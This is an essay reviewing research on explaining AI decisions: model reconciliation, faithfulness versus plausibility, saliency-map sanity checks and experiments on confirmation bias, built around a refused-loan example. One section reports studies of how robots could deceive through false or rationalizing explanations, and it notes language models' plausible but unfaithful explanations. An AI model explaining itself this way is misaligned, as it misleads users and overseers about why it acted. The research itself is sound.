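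A harder problem is that the robot may be wrong. Model reconciliation moves the human's beliefs towards the robot's model, so it also passes on any errors in that model. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) traces part of the problem to the original framework, which covered only people who watch an AI system and try to understand its decisions but have no way to respond.

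Sreedharan and colleagues describe a planning assistant, RADAR, that lets users dispute its explanations. In one example, a fire commander asks why a plan includes alerting the fire chief. RADAR's explanation is that the alert is required before sending out either rescuers or big fire engines. The commander agrees about the rescuers but rejects the claim about the engines, so RADAR changes its model and makes a new plan. This works because the commander knows about firefighting. A loan applicant could correct the income figure on their form, but they cannot tell whether the lender's software really takes their browser into account.

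*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to hold this kind of conversation. Moorman and colleagues assume that neither the human nor the robot starts with all the relevant facts. The human can interrupt at any time, and the robot asks for clarification when the human does something it didn't predict. The language model then identifies which facts each side is missing. The process ends when each side can predict the other's actions closely enough, which is a more demanding goal than getting the human to approve one plan. Moorman and colleagues propose to test the system by having people and a robot organise a dinner party. Both sides would start with incomplete but correct beliefs, so the experiment would not show what happens when one of them is mistaken.

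Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm designed for people with severe motor impairments. The system has no explicit model of the user, because the user's question shows what they expected. If someone asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model searches the robot's database for a matching object. It then checks whether the robot can currently see the object, has the skill to perform the action, and needs to complete another step first.

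The user can also correct the robot. If the robot won't put something in the microwave because its model lists the door as closed, the user can reply, "But the microwave is open!", and the system changes the entry. If an object is missing from the model, the system first checks the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't help, it adds the object on the user's word. This is sensible when the user can see the kitchen better than the robot can, but it assumes that the user, rather than the robot, is right.

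In both systems, the language model translates between a person and a robot whose beliefs are already written down as separate facts. Reconciling the user's beliefs with the language model's own reasoning would be much harder, because there is no similar list of facts to compare them with.

### Corrections that are false

The cost condition refers only to the human's updated model. A separate rule keeps explanations honest by requiring every correction to agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that a planner without this rule could deceive people.

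Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, show how easily this could happen. A commander asks a robot for a photograph of a swimming pool and wonders why it is taking such a roundabout route. The true explanation requires two corrections to the commander's map, because there is rubble in two places. The robot could also make its route the best one on that map with a single false correction, by saying either that there is no door between the engine room and the pool or that rubble is blocking the door. The false explanation is complete and shorter than the true one, so a program that looked only for the smallest complete explanation would choose it.

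They then remove the requirement that the plan be the best one in the robot's own model. This leaves a method for making any chosen plan look good, which they call a "persuasion process". As with the scores for the refused loan, an explanation can do well without referring to what the system actually did.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati reply that robots won't do this by accident, because someone would have to program them to use false corrections. That is true of deliberate lies, but the rule requires corrections to agree with the robot's model, not with the world, so a faulty sensor could produce a false correction without anyone intending it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also make an exception for what minimal explanations leave out. In their story, a wall near the pool has collapsed, which seems to open another route. The robot doesn't mention that rubble blocks this route too, so its plan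 looks odd again when the commander discovers the gap in the wall.

They also point out that the truth is easier to compute than an invented falsehood. A program looking for true corrections has a fixed target, the robot's model, while a program inventing falsehoods has to search a much larger set of possible models. This is reassuring about inventions, but not about lies that deny something in the robot's model, such as the existence of a door, which they say are the easiest lies to find.

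A better reason for honesty is that people and robots will often work together for a long time, and lies damage trust once they are discovered. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 people online about similar rescue scenarios in which a human deceived a human, a robot deceived a human or a human deceived a robot. Participants were fairly open to a false explanation that was simpler than the truth, and about 60% approved when the listener was a robot. When they learned that their teammate would probably find out, the approval disappeared except when the listener was a robot. The situations were imaginary, but the answers suggest that people's tolerance for such lies depends largely on whether the lies are likely to be discovered.

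Participants were even more comfortable with an explanation that was true of the building but had played no part in choosing the route. Only 15% objected when one human gave it to another, and support was higher when a robot gave it. An explanation like this corrects the listener's map but misreports how the explainer reached the decision, which the cost condition can't detect either.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare such robots with doctors, who once had more freedom to deceive patients for the patients' own good. Support for the practice has fallen, and when treatment went wrong, courts have usually sided with patients who had not given proper consent. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should avoid deception or get people's consent to it beforehand.

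Inventing a believable falsehood also takes what Sreedharan and colleagues call "imagination", which planning programs lack but which they suggest language models could supply. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) introduces a task that requires much the same skill, in which a model must explain how two apparently contradictory statements could both be true. This skill is a problem for Jacovi and colleagues' test, which relies on contradictions to expose mistakes. If the refused applicant is puzzled that a lower-earning neighbour got a loan, a language model could suggest that the neighbour has banked there for twenty years. That would remove the contradiction whether or not the lender's software uses the length of time someone has been a customer.

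## The view that explanations should be judged by faithfulness and not by fit

A language model can probably find a sensible reason for almost any decision. People who judge explanations by faithfulness don't give an explanation credit for sounding sensible. They want it to report what made the system produce its output, and they treat its agreement with anyone's beliefs as a separate matter.

Researchers often blur faithfulness and fit, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls the confusion dangerous. One of its examples is a system with a separate component that writes an explanation for each decision. If developers train that component on explanations written by people, it learns to imitate those explanations, and nothing in the training ties its text to how the system decided. A lender could train such a component on thousands of old refusal letters. The component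 would often write "low income" because loan officers did, and it might well do so for an applicant the software had refused because of their browser.

### Scoring explanations against human ones

Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing the system's explanation with a person's. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a benchmark called HateExplain, in which annotators highlight the parts of a text that justify their decision. An explanation method scores well if it highlights the same words. For images, annotators mark the object, and a test called the pointing game counts how often the explanation's highest-ranked pixel falls on it.

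Of 181 papers that introduced an explanation method and tested it quantitatively, 68 scored explanations on this kind of agreement, more than used any other criterion. The counts come from the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, as cited by Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*

Jin and colleagues think researchers began judging explanations by their agreement with people because they were used to testing predictions that way. Comparing a classifier's labels with annotators' labels makes sense when testing whether it recognises birds. But an explanation is about the classifier, so it should be checked against what the classifier did, which the annotators don't know. Jin and colleagues compare explanation methods to microscopes and MRI scanners. A scanner isn't better just because it shows what the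 doctor expected to see.

They also make a causal argument. Both scores depend on the explanation, but plausibility also depends on what people believe, and faithfulness on the model. They conclude that once the explanation is fixed, knowing one score doesn't help you predict the other.

This view is a little too strong, because people's beliefs and the model may have a common source, in which case fit is some evidence of faithfulness. Borrowers with low incomes default more often, so experienced loan officers and software trained on loan records will both tend to learn that pattern. "Low income" is therefore a decent guess at why the software rejected an applicant. But the officer could have made that guess without an explanation, and it fails when the software has learned something that people haven't.

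### A convincing map from a filter that knows nothing

An edge detector is an old image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture, so it will trace a bird in a photograph. It needs no training and has no access to any classifier.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector and found some of them strikingly similar. Someone who mistook the edge detector's output for an explanation of the label "bird" might well accept it, because it outlines the bird, where they would have looked themselves. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

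They then ran two tests to find out which saliency methods depend on the classifier at all. In one, they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it memorised its training set but did no better than chance on new images. A map that reflects what a classifier has learned should change a lot in both tests.

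Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers were random. GradCAM and plain gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would change the score, passed both tests. Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. The map almost immediately stopped correctly showing which pixels counted for the label and which against, but the bird's shape stayed visible after several layers had become random, so a person looking at the pictures would probably have missed the change.

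Adebayo and colleagues worked out why edges appear in the gradients of a very simple network with one layer of filters. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform patch of sky but changes where the sky meets a bird, so the bird's outline shows up whatever the filters have learned. They suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

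The tests can only rule methods out, because a map that changes with the model may still represent it inaccurately. But the tests do show that a map can look right for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

### Faithful explanations of badly behaved models

Plausibility scores can also be wrong in the opposite direction, when an explanation scores low because it is accurate. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed this with a model so simple that its explanation is beyond dispute. The model recognises handwritten digits by multiplying each pixel's value by a weight and adding the results, so each product is exactly what that pixel contributed.

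They changed the weights on the top-left pixel until it contributed more than any other pixel to the score of every digit. All the scores rose by the same amount, so the predictions didn't change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The explanation was perfectly faithful before and after the change, but its pointing game score fell from 100% to 0% because the highest-ranked pixel was now never on the digit.

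The corner pixel raises the scores for 7 and 1 equally, so one could argue that it is no reason for choosing 7 over 1 and that a good explanation would leave it out. But that is not why the pointing game gave 0%, since it would have given the same result if the corner had decided every case.

In another demonstration, Wang and Wang made changes to photographs that people couldn't see but that raised an untrained network's accuracy from 0.102% to 99.956%. GradCAM's maps for the altered photographs looked worse than those for a trained network. GradCAM would therefore score poorly on plausibility, even though its maps may have correctly shown that the untrained network wasn't relying on the objects.

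Wang and Wang argue that a mismatch with human knowledge should count against the model, and that the purpose of explanations is to find such mismatches. If a developer at the lender sees "browser" on a thousand refusals, they can ask whether the software should be using it. A developer who had picked the explanation method with the best plausibility score would be more likely to see "income" on those refusals instead.

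Some evaluators still check plausibility before faithfulness. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, first compares explanations with experts' annotations, on the grounds that an explanation that doesn't match them may lack meaningful insight. This order saves effort, but it would also reject a saliency map that correctly showed a classifier relying on the edges of an X-ray, without checking whether the map was faithful. Checking faithfulness first would avoid this.

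However, nobody has a reliable faithfulness check for large networks, as Wang and Wang admit. A common check blanks out the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measures how fast the prediction gets worse. When they tried it, blanking out random pixels at first worsened the prediction more than following GradCAM's ranking did. This seems to be partly because scattered blank pixels make an image unlike anything the network saw in training. The test therefore can't settle which explanation is more faithful. Judging explanations by faithfulness remains partly an aspiration, though this doesn't make plausibility a good substitute.

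### Who benefits from a plausible explanation?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also object to plausibility on ethical grounds. People give explanations for purposes such as teaching, checking what someone has understood, finding out what went wrong, and justifying themselves. Justification mainly serves the explainer. Someone who asks an AI system for an explanation wants to understand its decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. If developers optimise the system to persuade, its goal differs from the user's, and this matters most when the decision is wrong.

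They illustrate the problem with an imaginary film review. The reviewer enjoyed a film about the history of Iran and was disappointed only that it was so short. The system has a selector, which picks out a few words, and a predictor, which sees only those words and decides whether the review is positive. Suppose "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in the training data, and changing it to "Hawaii" would turn this prediction from negative to positive. The developers have trained the selector to pick words that people would highlight, and people avoid citing a country as a reason. So the selector responds to "Iran" by passing on "disappointed", and the predictor returns "negative".

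A user who sees "disappointed" highlighted will think the system misread a mild complaint, and will not learn about Iran. Yet the highlight is faithful by the usual standard for such systems, because the predictor received only that word.

Faithfulness in this narrow sense can also produce useless explanations. The selector might mark words near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, which would encode the decision in the position of the highlight, whatever the words were. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To see whether it could happen, they trained a separate classifier on only the positions of highlighted words. On one set of film reviews, it recovered a system's decisions 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nothing in the system's design prevented it from using the positions, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

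They keep the requirement of faithfulness and add another, that an explanation work the way users assume it does. In the system they propose, the predictor first reads the whole review and makes a decision. The selector then searches for words that lead to the same decision on their own, so users can safely read the highlights as supporting evidence. This guarantee is modest, because if "disappointed" alone is enough for a negative prediction, the new system could still highlight it and leave out "Iran".

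Jin and colleagues agree with defenders of fit that an explanation nobody understands is useless, but they deny that an explanation must match users' beliefs to be understood. They describe a classifier that tells bees from flies, with a saliency map that highlights a flower. The map is confusing on its own, but a caption saying that the highlighted area is a flower lets users see that the classifier relies on flowers to recognise bees, which is a bad reason but a clear one. Similarly, a refusal letter that gives "browser" as a reason could explain how it is linked with past defaults.

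### Four explanations of a refused loan

An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful, and familiar or surprising to its reader. This gives four cases for the refused loan.

| Explanation | What the letter gives as the reason | What the software used | What the applicant would probably do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and familiar | Low income | Income | Accept it and ask for a smaller loan, or wait until they earn more | The next application has a better chance |
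| Faithful and surprising | Browser | Browser | Complain, or apply again from another browser | The lender may discover a fault in its software |
| Unfaithful and familiar | Low income | Browser | Accept it and try to earn more | The effort may achieve nothing, and the fault stays hidden |
| Unfaithful and surprising | Browser | Income | Complain, or apply again from another browser | The second refusal casts doubt on the explanation |

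An applicant can't tell from the letter whether its explanation is faithful, and will probably want to find out if the reason given is "browser" but has no cause to wonder if it is "low income". An unfaithful explanation is therefore more dangerous when it is familiar. The applicant wastes a year, and the loan officer, who has no reason to check either, becomes surer that the software uses income the way officers do. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations of this kind, which hid the unfairness of an AI model for bail decisions, increased trust in the model among 47 law students.

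Surprising explanations have drawbacks too. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanations for language models, notes that an unreasonable-looking explanation may point to a fault in the model or in the explanation method. A lender that wrongly blamed the model might rebuild software that was working properly. Many applicants will also throw the letter away. A surprising but faithful explanation helps only if someone follows it up, and that person needs to know enough about lending to see that "browser" is odd. The experienced loan officer's beliefs can therefore help find faults in the software, provided nobody has already adjusted the explanation to fit those beliefs.

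In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady sort the outcomes for language models in a similar way. If an explanation is complete and faithful, users come to understand the model when the explanation matches what they thought or when they change their minds. Users who won't change their minds start to rationalise, inventing reasons for what they see. If the explanation is unfaithful, sceptical users learn nothing but come to little harm, while those who believe it form a false picture of the model.

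Sevastjanova and El-Assady worry most about unfaithful explanations that change the user's mind. The explanation "low income" does harm that is harder to notice, because it doesn't change the officer's beliefs about lending. Sevastjanova and El-Assady also want explanations to take users' mental models into account, so they don't see faithfulness as sufficient.

### When the decision itself is wrong

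Even a faithful and familiar explanation can do harm if it makes a wrong decision look right. Jin and colleagues use the term "misleading explanations" only for plausible explanations of wrong decisions. They prove that a person and an AI system together can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone if explanations are as plausible for wrong decisions as for right ones and plausibility determines how often people accept them.

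Suppose the lender's software is right about 80% of applicants and the loan officer about 70%. The officer accepts 90% of the software's recommendations, whether or not they are right, and decides the rest alone. Their joint accuracy is a weighted average:

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79%

Now suppose the officer accepts 90% of the right recommendations but only 30% of the wrong ones. They accept a correct recommendation for 72% of applicants. They decide alone for another 22%, and if they are right about 70% of those, that adds 15.4 points:

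72% + 0.7 × 22% = 87.4%

Jin and colleagues conclude that explanations should be more plausible when the system is right than when it is wrong. Developers would find this hard to do deliberately, because if they could tell which decisions were wrong, they would correct them. Faithful explanations might partly have this effect, if software that makes bad decisions often makes them for reasons that look bad. The proof also leaves out everything else that might affect the officer, such as having met the applicant.

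### Plausibility as one criterion among several

Most researchers who evaluate explanations still use plausibility as a criterion. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on automatic ways of scoring explanations and sorted these methods into 41 groups. It lists seven criteria for a good explanation, including plausibility, which it defines as alignment with human expectations. Twelve of the groups measure plausibility, and 18 measure faithfulness.

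This looks like a direct rejection of the case against plausibility, but Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that people judging by appearance can't tell a faulty model from a faulty explanation. Ten of the twelve groups also apply to explanations by example, such as counterfactuals, where plausibility often has a different meaning. One group, for instance, measures whether a person could act on the suggested change. A counterfactual in which the applicant gets the loan if they are ten years younger may be entirely faithful, but it is poor advice. Preferring a true counterfactual that the applicant can use doesn't reduce faithfulness, but scoring a saliency map by its overlap with a human drawing is much harder to defend.

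Improving either faithfulness or plausibility need not damage the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports human evaluations of explanations that had been made more faithful. People generally found them less redundant and more helpful, although plausibility and measured faithfulness did not always improve together.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

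Language models tend to write very plausible explanations of their own answers, but Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that these explanations are faithful. A model has no access to the process that produced its answer, and asking for an explanation can change the answer. The usual faithfulness tests also work badly. They remove the words that an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes, but a language model may change its answer because of a missing comma, or keep it even when all the relevant words are removed.

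An opinion paper proposes also judging these explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, which it calls actionability. Researchers could give explanations to one group and not to another, then compare how accurate each group is, how long it takes and how often it wrongly overrules the system. The proposal has no results yet.

Herrewijnen and colleagues present actionability as a complement to faithfulness, and say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Elsewhere they suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to weigh, whose value doesn't depend on showing how the model reached its answer. These two positions are hard to combine, but each suits a different situation. A doctor who asks a model for the evidence for and against a diagnosis can check that evidence against the patient, so it hardly matters whether the model relied on it.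 A refused applicant who asks why the lender's software turned them down has nothing to check the answer against. Advice to earn more is easy to act on, but the applicant may need a year to find out it was wrong.

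## Do people accept explanations because they match their beliefs?

A loan applicant who can't check the reason given for a refusal can still compare it with what they already believe about lending. Those who favor explanations that fit users' beliefs expect people to reject reasons that don't match what they believe. Critics of relying on plausibility fear that people accept any reason that does match. Experiments can test both claims.

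Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) give the most exact account of the comparison in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They think people start by assuming an AI system will label a picture as they would. Someone who knows nothing about the software therefore uses their domain model to fill the gap in their system model. People then compare the saliency map with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible label. If it looks like the one they would have drawn for "quill", they become more inclined to think the system answered "quill".

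Yang and colleagues turn this into a calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

belief in a label after seeing the map = (prior belief in the label × likelihood of the map given the label) ÷ (sum of that product over all the labels)

The likelihood measures how readily the user would have given this map as the reason for that label. It depends on *s*, the similarity between the map on the screen and the one the user would have drawn, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match:

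likelihood = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − *s*))

The decay rate λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the two maps diverge. The exponential shape comes from psychologist Roger Shepard's work on how people generalise from one thing to similar things.

Suppose a picture shows a toaster, and the system may have labelled it either "toaster" or "quill". A user thinks "toaster" is 80% likely because that is what they would say themselves. The saliency map has a similarity of 0.3 to the map they would have drawn for "toaster" and 0.7 to the one for "quill". With λ at 5, the likelihoods are:

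toaster: 5 × exp(−5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.15

quill: 5 × exp(−5 × 0.3) ≈ 1.12

Bayes' rule then gives the user's new belief in "quill":

(0.2 × 1.12) ÷ (0.2 × 1.12 + 0.8 × 0.15) ≈ 0.65

The map has raised the user's belief in "quill" from 0.20 to about 0.65. The same map would have raised it to only 0.28 for a user who started out 95% sure of "toaster". Both users treat the map as equally strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds on "quill" by about 7.4 for each of them, but the second user started with lower odds. Holding on to a strong belief is therefore not a bias in itself.

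The calculation does not depend on how the system works, so an edge detector's output could change the user's mind as much as a faithful map could.

### Guessing a classifier's answers

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 pictures, each paired with its true label and a wrong one. Participants guessed which label an image classifier had chosen. The classifier had labelled 30 pictures correctly and 59 incorrectly. One group of 41 people guessed without any explanation, and another 46 saw saliency maps. Other participants outlined the parts of each picture that they thought mattered for a given label, and the researchers used the average outline as an estimate of the map a user would have drawn.

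Without maps, people guessed 73% of the time that the classifier had picked the true label, but it had done so for only 34% of the pictures. This could be because people expect the system to find easy what they find easy, or simply because they have heard that image classifiers are good. An earlier paper, *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), predicted that if people project their own abilities onto the system, they should be especially likely to expect a right answer when the category is familiar to them.

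The maps made people's guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate for pictures the classifier had got wrong, and slightly less accurate for those it had got right. The theory predicted how well people would do on each picture with a rank correlation of 0.86, though it had no information about where the classifier had failed. Some of this success comes from the unaided guesses the theory starts from. But a version that used only those guesses did worse, so the comparison with people's own drawings improved the predictions.

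For 33 of the 89 pictures, people guessed less accurately with the map than without it. The theory accounts for these cases too, because a map can resemble what people would draw for a label the classifier didn't choose. A designer could in principle use the theory to find such maps before showing them to anyone.

Participants had to say what the classifier had answered, not whether they trusted it or would act on its advice. The test also required human drawings for every picture. Yang and colleagues think the theory could extend to tables and text, but a lender would first need a way to measure how similar the reason "browser" is to the one an applicant would have given.

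### The belief that came back

If a saliency map can change what people think about a classifier, a feature attribution might also change what they think about the world. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested this in two experiments in *Expl(AI)ned*.

In Study 1, 607 laypeople played investors. In each round they had 10 units of money, which they could keep or lend to a borrower. If the borrower repaid, the investor ended up with 20 units, and otherwise with nothing. The borrowers were people from an earlier study who had already decided whether to repay. Investors saw ten traits of each borrower, including patience, competitiveness and agreeableness.

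The investors first made ten decisions alone. They then made 20 decisions about new borrowers with the help of an AI system that predicted who would repay. Some investors saw only the predictions, while others also saw LIME explanations, which used coloured bars to show how much each trait had counted for or against the borrower. Finally, everyone decided about the original ten borrowers again, without help and without being told that these were the same people. The investors never saw the outcomes of their decisions, so they couldn't learn from them.

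At the start, investors gave agreeableness far more weight than any other trait, but the explanations showed that it hardly affected the predictions. They also showed that competitiveness counted heavily against a borrower and patience heavily in favour, which matched investors' existing leanings.

| Trait | How the explanations compared with investors' beliefs | Change in weight while explanations were visible | Change in weight afterwards |
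|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Agreed that it counts against repayment | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Agreed that it counts in favour | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Disagreed, since it hardly mattered | −45% | No significant change |

Investors followed the explanation about agreeableness while they could see it, then returned to their old belief when they no longer could. The beliefs that the explanations had confirmed stayed stronger. Investors who saw only predictions made no lasting change to the weight they gave any trait.

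Bauer and colleagues see a resemblance to confirmation bias. But the traits also differed in whether the explanations gave investors a reason to use them more (competitiveness and patience) or less (agreeableness). A long coloured bar may simply be easier to remember than a very short one. Study 1 also inferred beliefs from lending decisions instead of measuring them directly.

The effect on performance is clearer. Both groups began by getting about 60% of their decisions right. Investors who then saw only predictions got 63.1% right, while those who also saw explanations got 57.5%. The gap persisted after the help ended, when the first group got 62.7% right and the second 56.5%.

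Most of the damage came from decisions about very competitive borrowers. When the system predicted that such a borrower would repay, investors who saw explanations refused to lend 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction. The system was usually right about these borrowers, so investors who saw explanations made the right decision less often (53.5% of cases, compared with 78.9%). The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so an investor who saw the long negative bar and overruled the prediction was in effect counting competitiveness twice.

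This complicates the case for faithful explanations. The bars may have accurately shown how the system scored competitiveness, and they matched investors' beliefs, but they still led to worse decisions. A loan officer could make the same mistake with a letter that correctly lists low income as a negative factor for an applicant the software recommends overall.

### What property experts learned

In Study 2, Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs directly. They recruited 153 people from the German property industry to estimate the asking price per square metre of real apartments. The apartments differed in whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted for the Green party.

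The experts first used sliders to show how many euros they thought each feature added to or took off the price, and rated their confidence. They then priced eight apartments with no help, with an AI system's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP explanations. Afterwards they set the sliders again. Experts with no help changed their estimates by €166 on average, those who saw only predictions by €165, and those who also saw explanations by €299. The experienced professionals did learn from the explanations, so they were not rejecting everything new.

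How much the experts learned depended on what they had believed before. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as agreeing with an expert if it matched the expert's earlier belief about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. They then estimated the explanation's pull, meaning how many cents of each euro in the attribution carried over into the expert's later belief. The table also converts the pull into euros for an attribution of €600.

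| Experts' prior beliefs | Pull if the explanation conflicted | Pull if it agreed | Effect of €600 if it conflicted | Effect of €600 if it agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.303 | 0.469 | €182 | €281 |
| Held with low confidence | 0.344 | 0.451 | €206 | €271 |
| Held with high confidence | 0.145 | 0.446 | €87 | €268 |

Agreement therefore increased an explanation's influence by about half overall. It tripled the influence when experts were confident in their beliefs, but when they had low confidence, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Explanations that agreed with experts influenced confident and unconfident ones about equally, while explanations that conflicted with their beliefs influenced confident experts less.

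These figures are the best evidence that matching a belief makes an explanation more influential, but they sort explanations crudely, by whether the expert agrees on the direction of an effect. An expert who thinks a balcony adds €50 counts as agreeing with an explanation in which it adds €600, while one who thinks it takes €50 off counts as disagreeing, although the two experts hold nearly the same belief. Conflicting explanations also tend to be further from what the expert thinks, so the results don't distinguish resistance to being contradicted from resistance to large corrections.

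The explanation method can affect whether experts feel that their beliefs are confirmed. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) argues that people read a causal story into a list of features, which can produce confirmation bias when the story overlaps with their prior beliefs. It also notes that adding a redundant feature to a model can change how SHAP ranks the existing ones. If developers gave the lender's software a second measure of earnings, SHAP might divide the importance between the two measures, and "income" could drop down the list. The loan officer would then find the explanation less familiar, even though earnings still counted as much in the decision as before.

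### Taking the lesson to another city

In the last task of Study 2, participants priced one apartment without any help. It was in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. The explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne had shown that having many Green voters in a district raised the price per square metre by about €652, and that having few lowered it by about €613.

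| Help the experts had received earlier | Average estimate, few Green voters | Average estimate, many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Experts who had seen explanations applied the pattern in Chemnitz, a city the explanations had not covered. Their two averages differ by €2,952, more than twice the €1,265 difference in the explanations for the western cities. Each expert priced only one Chemnitz apartment, so these averages come from small groups, and the effect for districts with many Green voters is statistically weaker. But the effect came from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most. Their estimates were, on average, no further from the actual prices than those of the other groups.

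Bauer and colleagues give the light-hearted example of a loan officer who learns from an explanation that the software looks at how people charge their phones, and who then judges his daughter's new boyfriend by the same standard. The example shows how an explanation of software can become a belief about people, as the officer carries what he learned from his system model into his domain model. If the explanation was unfaithful, or true only of the lender's own customers, he may go on using that belief where nobody can check it against the software.

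### Bias, or a reason to doubt the system?

Bauer and colleagues conclude that the property experts showed confirmation bias. They argue that people who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it matched their beliefs. This holds if people are certain how reliable the explanation is. Most users aren't, and they can have good reason to trust an explanation less when it surprises them. An experienced loan officer who sees "browser" in an explanation may reasonably doubt the explanation method before doubting thirty years of repayment records.

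A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. An explanation says that a feature adds €600 to the price. The expert had expected it to add €300 or, in the conflicting case, to take €300 off. The standard deviation of the expert's estimate is €300 in both cases. The expert thinks the explanation has an 80% chance of being sound, meaning that its typical error is €300. Otherwise it is worthless, and its figure was equally likely to be anything from −€2,500 to +€2,500.

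If the expert knew that the explanation was sound, then by Bayes' rule they should move halfway towards it, because their own belief and the explanation would be equally precise. If they knew it was worthless, they shouldn't move at all. When the explanation is €300 away from their belief, the chance that it is sound rises from 80% to about 94%, so they should move 47% of the way. When it is €900 away, the chance falls to about 66%, so they should move only 33% of the way. An unbiased expert would therefore show an asymmetry much like the one in Study 2.

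The invented numbers happen to be close to the results for low-confidence beliefs, 0.45 and 0.34, but other assumptions would have given different numbers. Comparing them with the results for confident experts is more useful. An imaginary expert with a standard deviation of €150 should move 0.19 of the way towards the agreeing explanation and 0.08 of the way towards the conflicting one. Someone who is surer of their belief should rely less on any explanation, including one that agrees with it.

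The real experts didn't behave like this. Explanations that agreed with their beliefs had a pull of about 0.45, whether or not the experts were confident. Doubt about the system can explain why confident experts resisted conflicting explanations, but not why they accepted agreeing ones so readily. Confirmation bias seems to explain that better. The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on 222 beliefs, and experts who rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 may not have held more precise beliefs than the rest.

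In Study 1, investors who saw explanations expected the system to be right 71.8% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who didn't. This is only weak evidence that the surprise about agreeableness didn't make investors doubt the system, because the explanations about competitiveness and patience may have restored any trust that the one about agreeableness reduced.

An experiment could better separate the two accounts by showing people explanations that are equally far from their beliefs. Someone who thinks a balcony adds €300 would see an explanation of either +€900 or −€300, each €600 away. Researchers could also tell some participants how often the explanation method had been right. A good track record should reduce the asymmetry if doubt causes it, but leave most of it if people simply dislike being contradicted.

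People don't always ignore a feature that conflicts with their beliefs. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) gave SHAP explanations to a group of counselors using an algorithm. The counselors made worse decisions when the explanation conflicted with what they believed about a feature. Wan and colleagues suggest that the conflict draws attention to that feature and away from others that matter. In Study 1 of Bauer and colleagues, a feature that confirmed investors' beliefs distracted them from the overall prediction. Perhaps part of the harm comes from showing people separate features, whatever they believe about them.

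### When the advice disagrees

Most other experiments measure whether people take an AI system's advice rather than what they come to believe about its reasons. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, showed mental-health professionals and psychology students a mock AI system for assessing patients and deciding what care they need (triage). Participants trusted its recommendations more, and were more inclined to accept them, when they matched their own first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match.

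In *'Just like I thought'*, police officers similarly followed recommendations that fitted their professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on how much they trusted the recommendations. This makes it less likely that a well-explained system will correct an officer's prejudices, but it also means that officers can resist a faulty system.

Laypeople seem much easier to persuade. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read short descriptions of patients and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard an AI voice recommend a diagnosis and briefly relate it to the symptoms. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that half agreed with the participant's choice and half didn't. The voice was human-like for some recommendations and machine-like for others.

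Participants changed their diagnosis after 45.7% of the recommendations that contradicted it and 1.2% of those that agreed with it. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale, while contradiction lowered it by only 0.09. They took 2.7 seconds to make their final choice after agreement and 6.0 seconds after contradiction. The voice did not affect any of these measures, although participants found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy.

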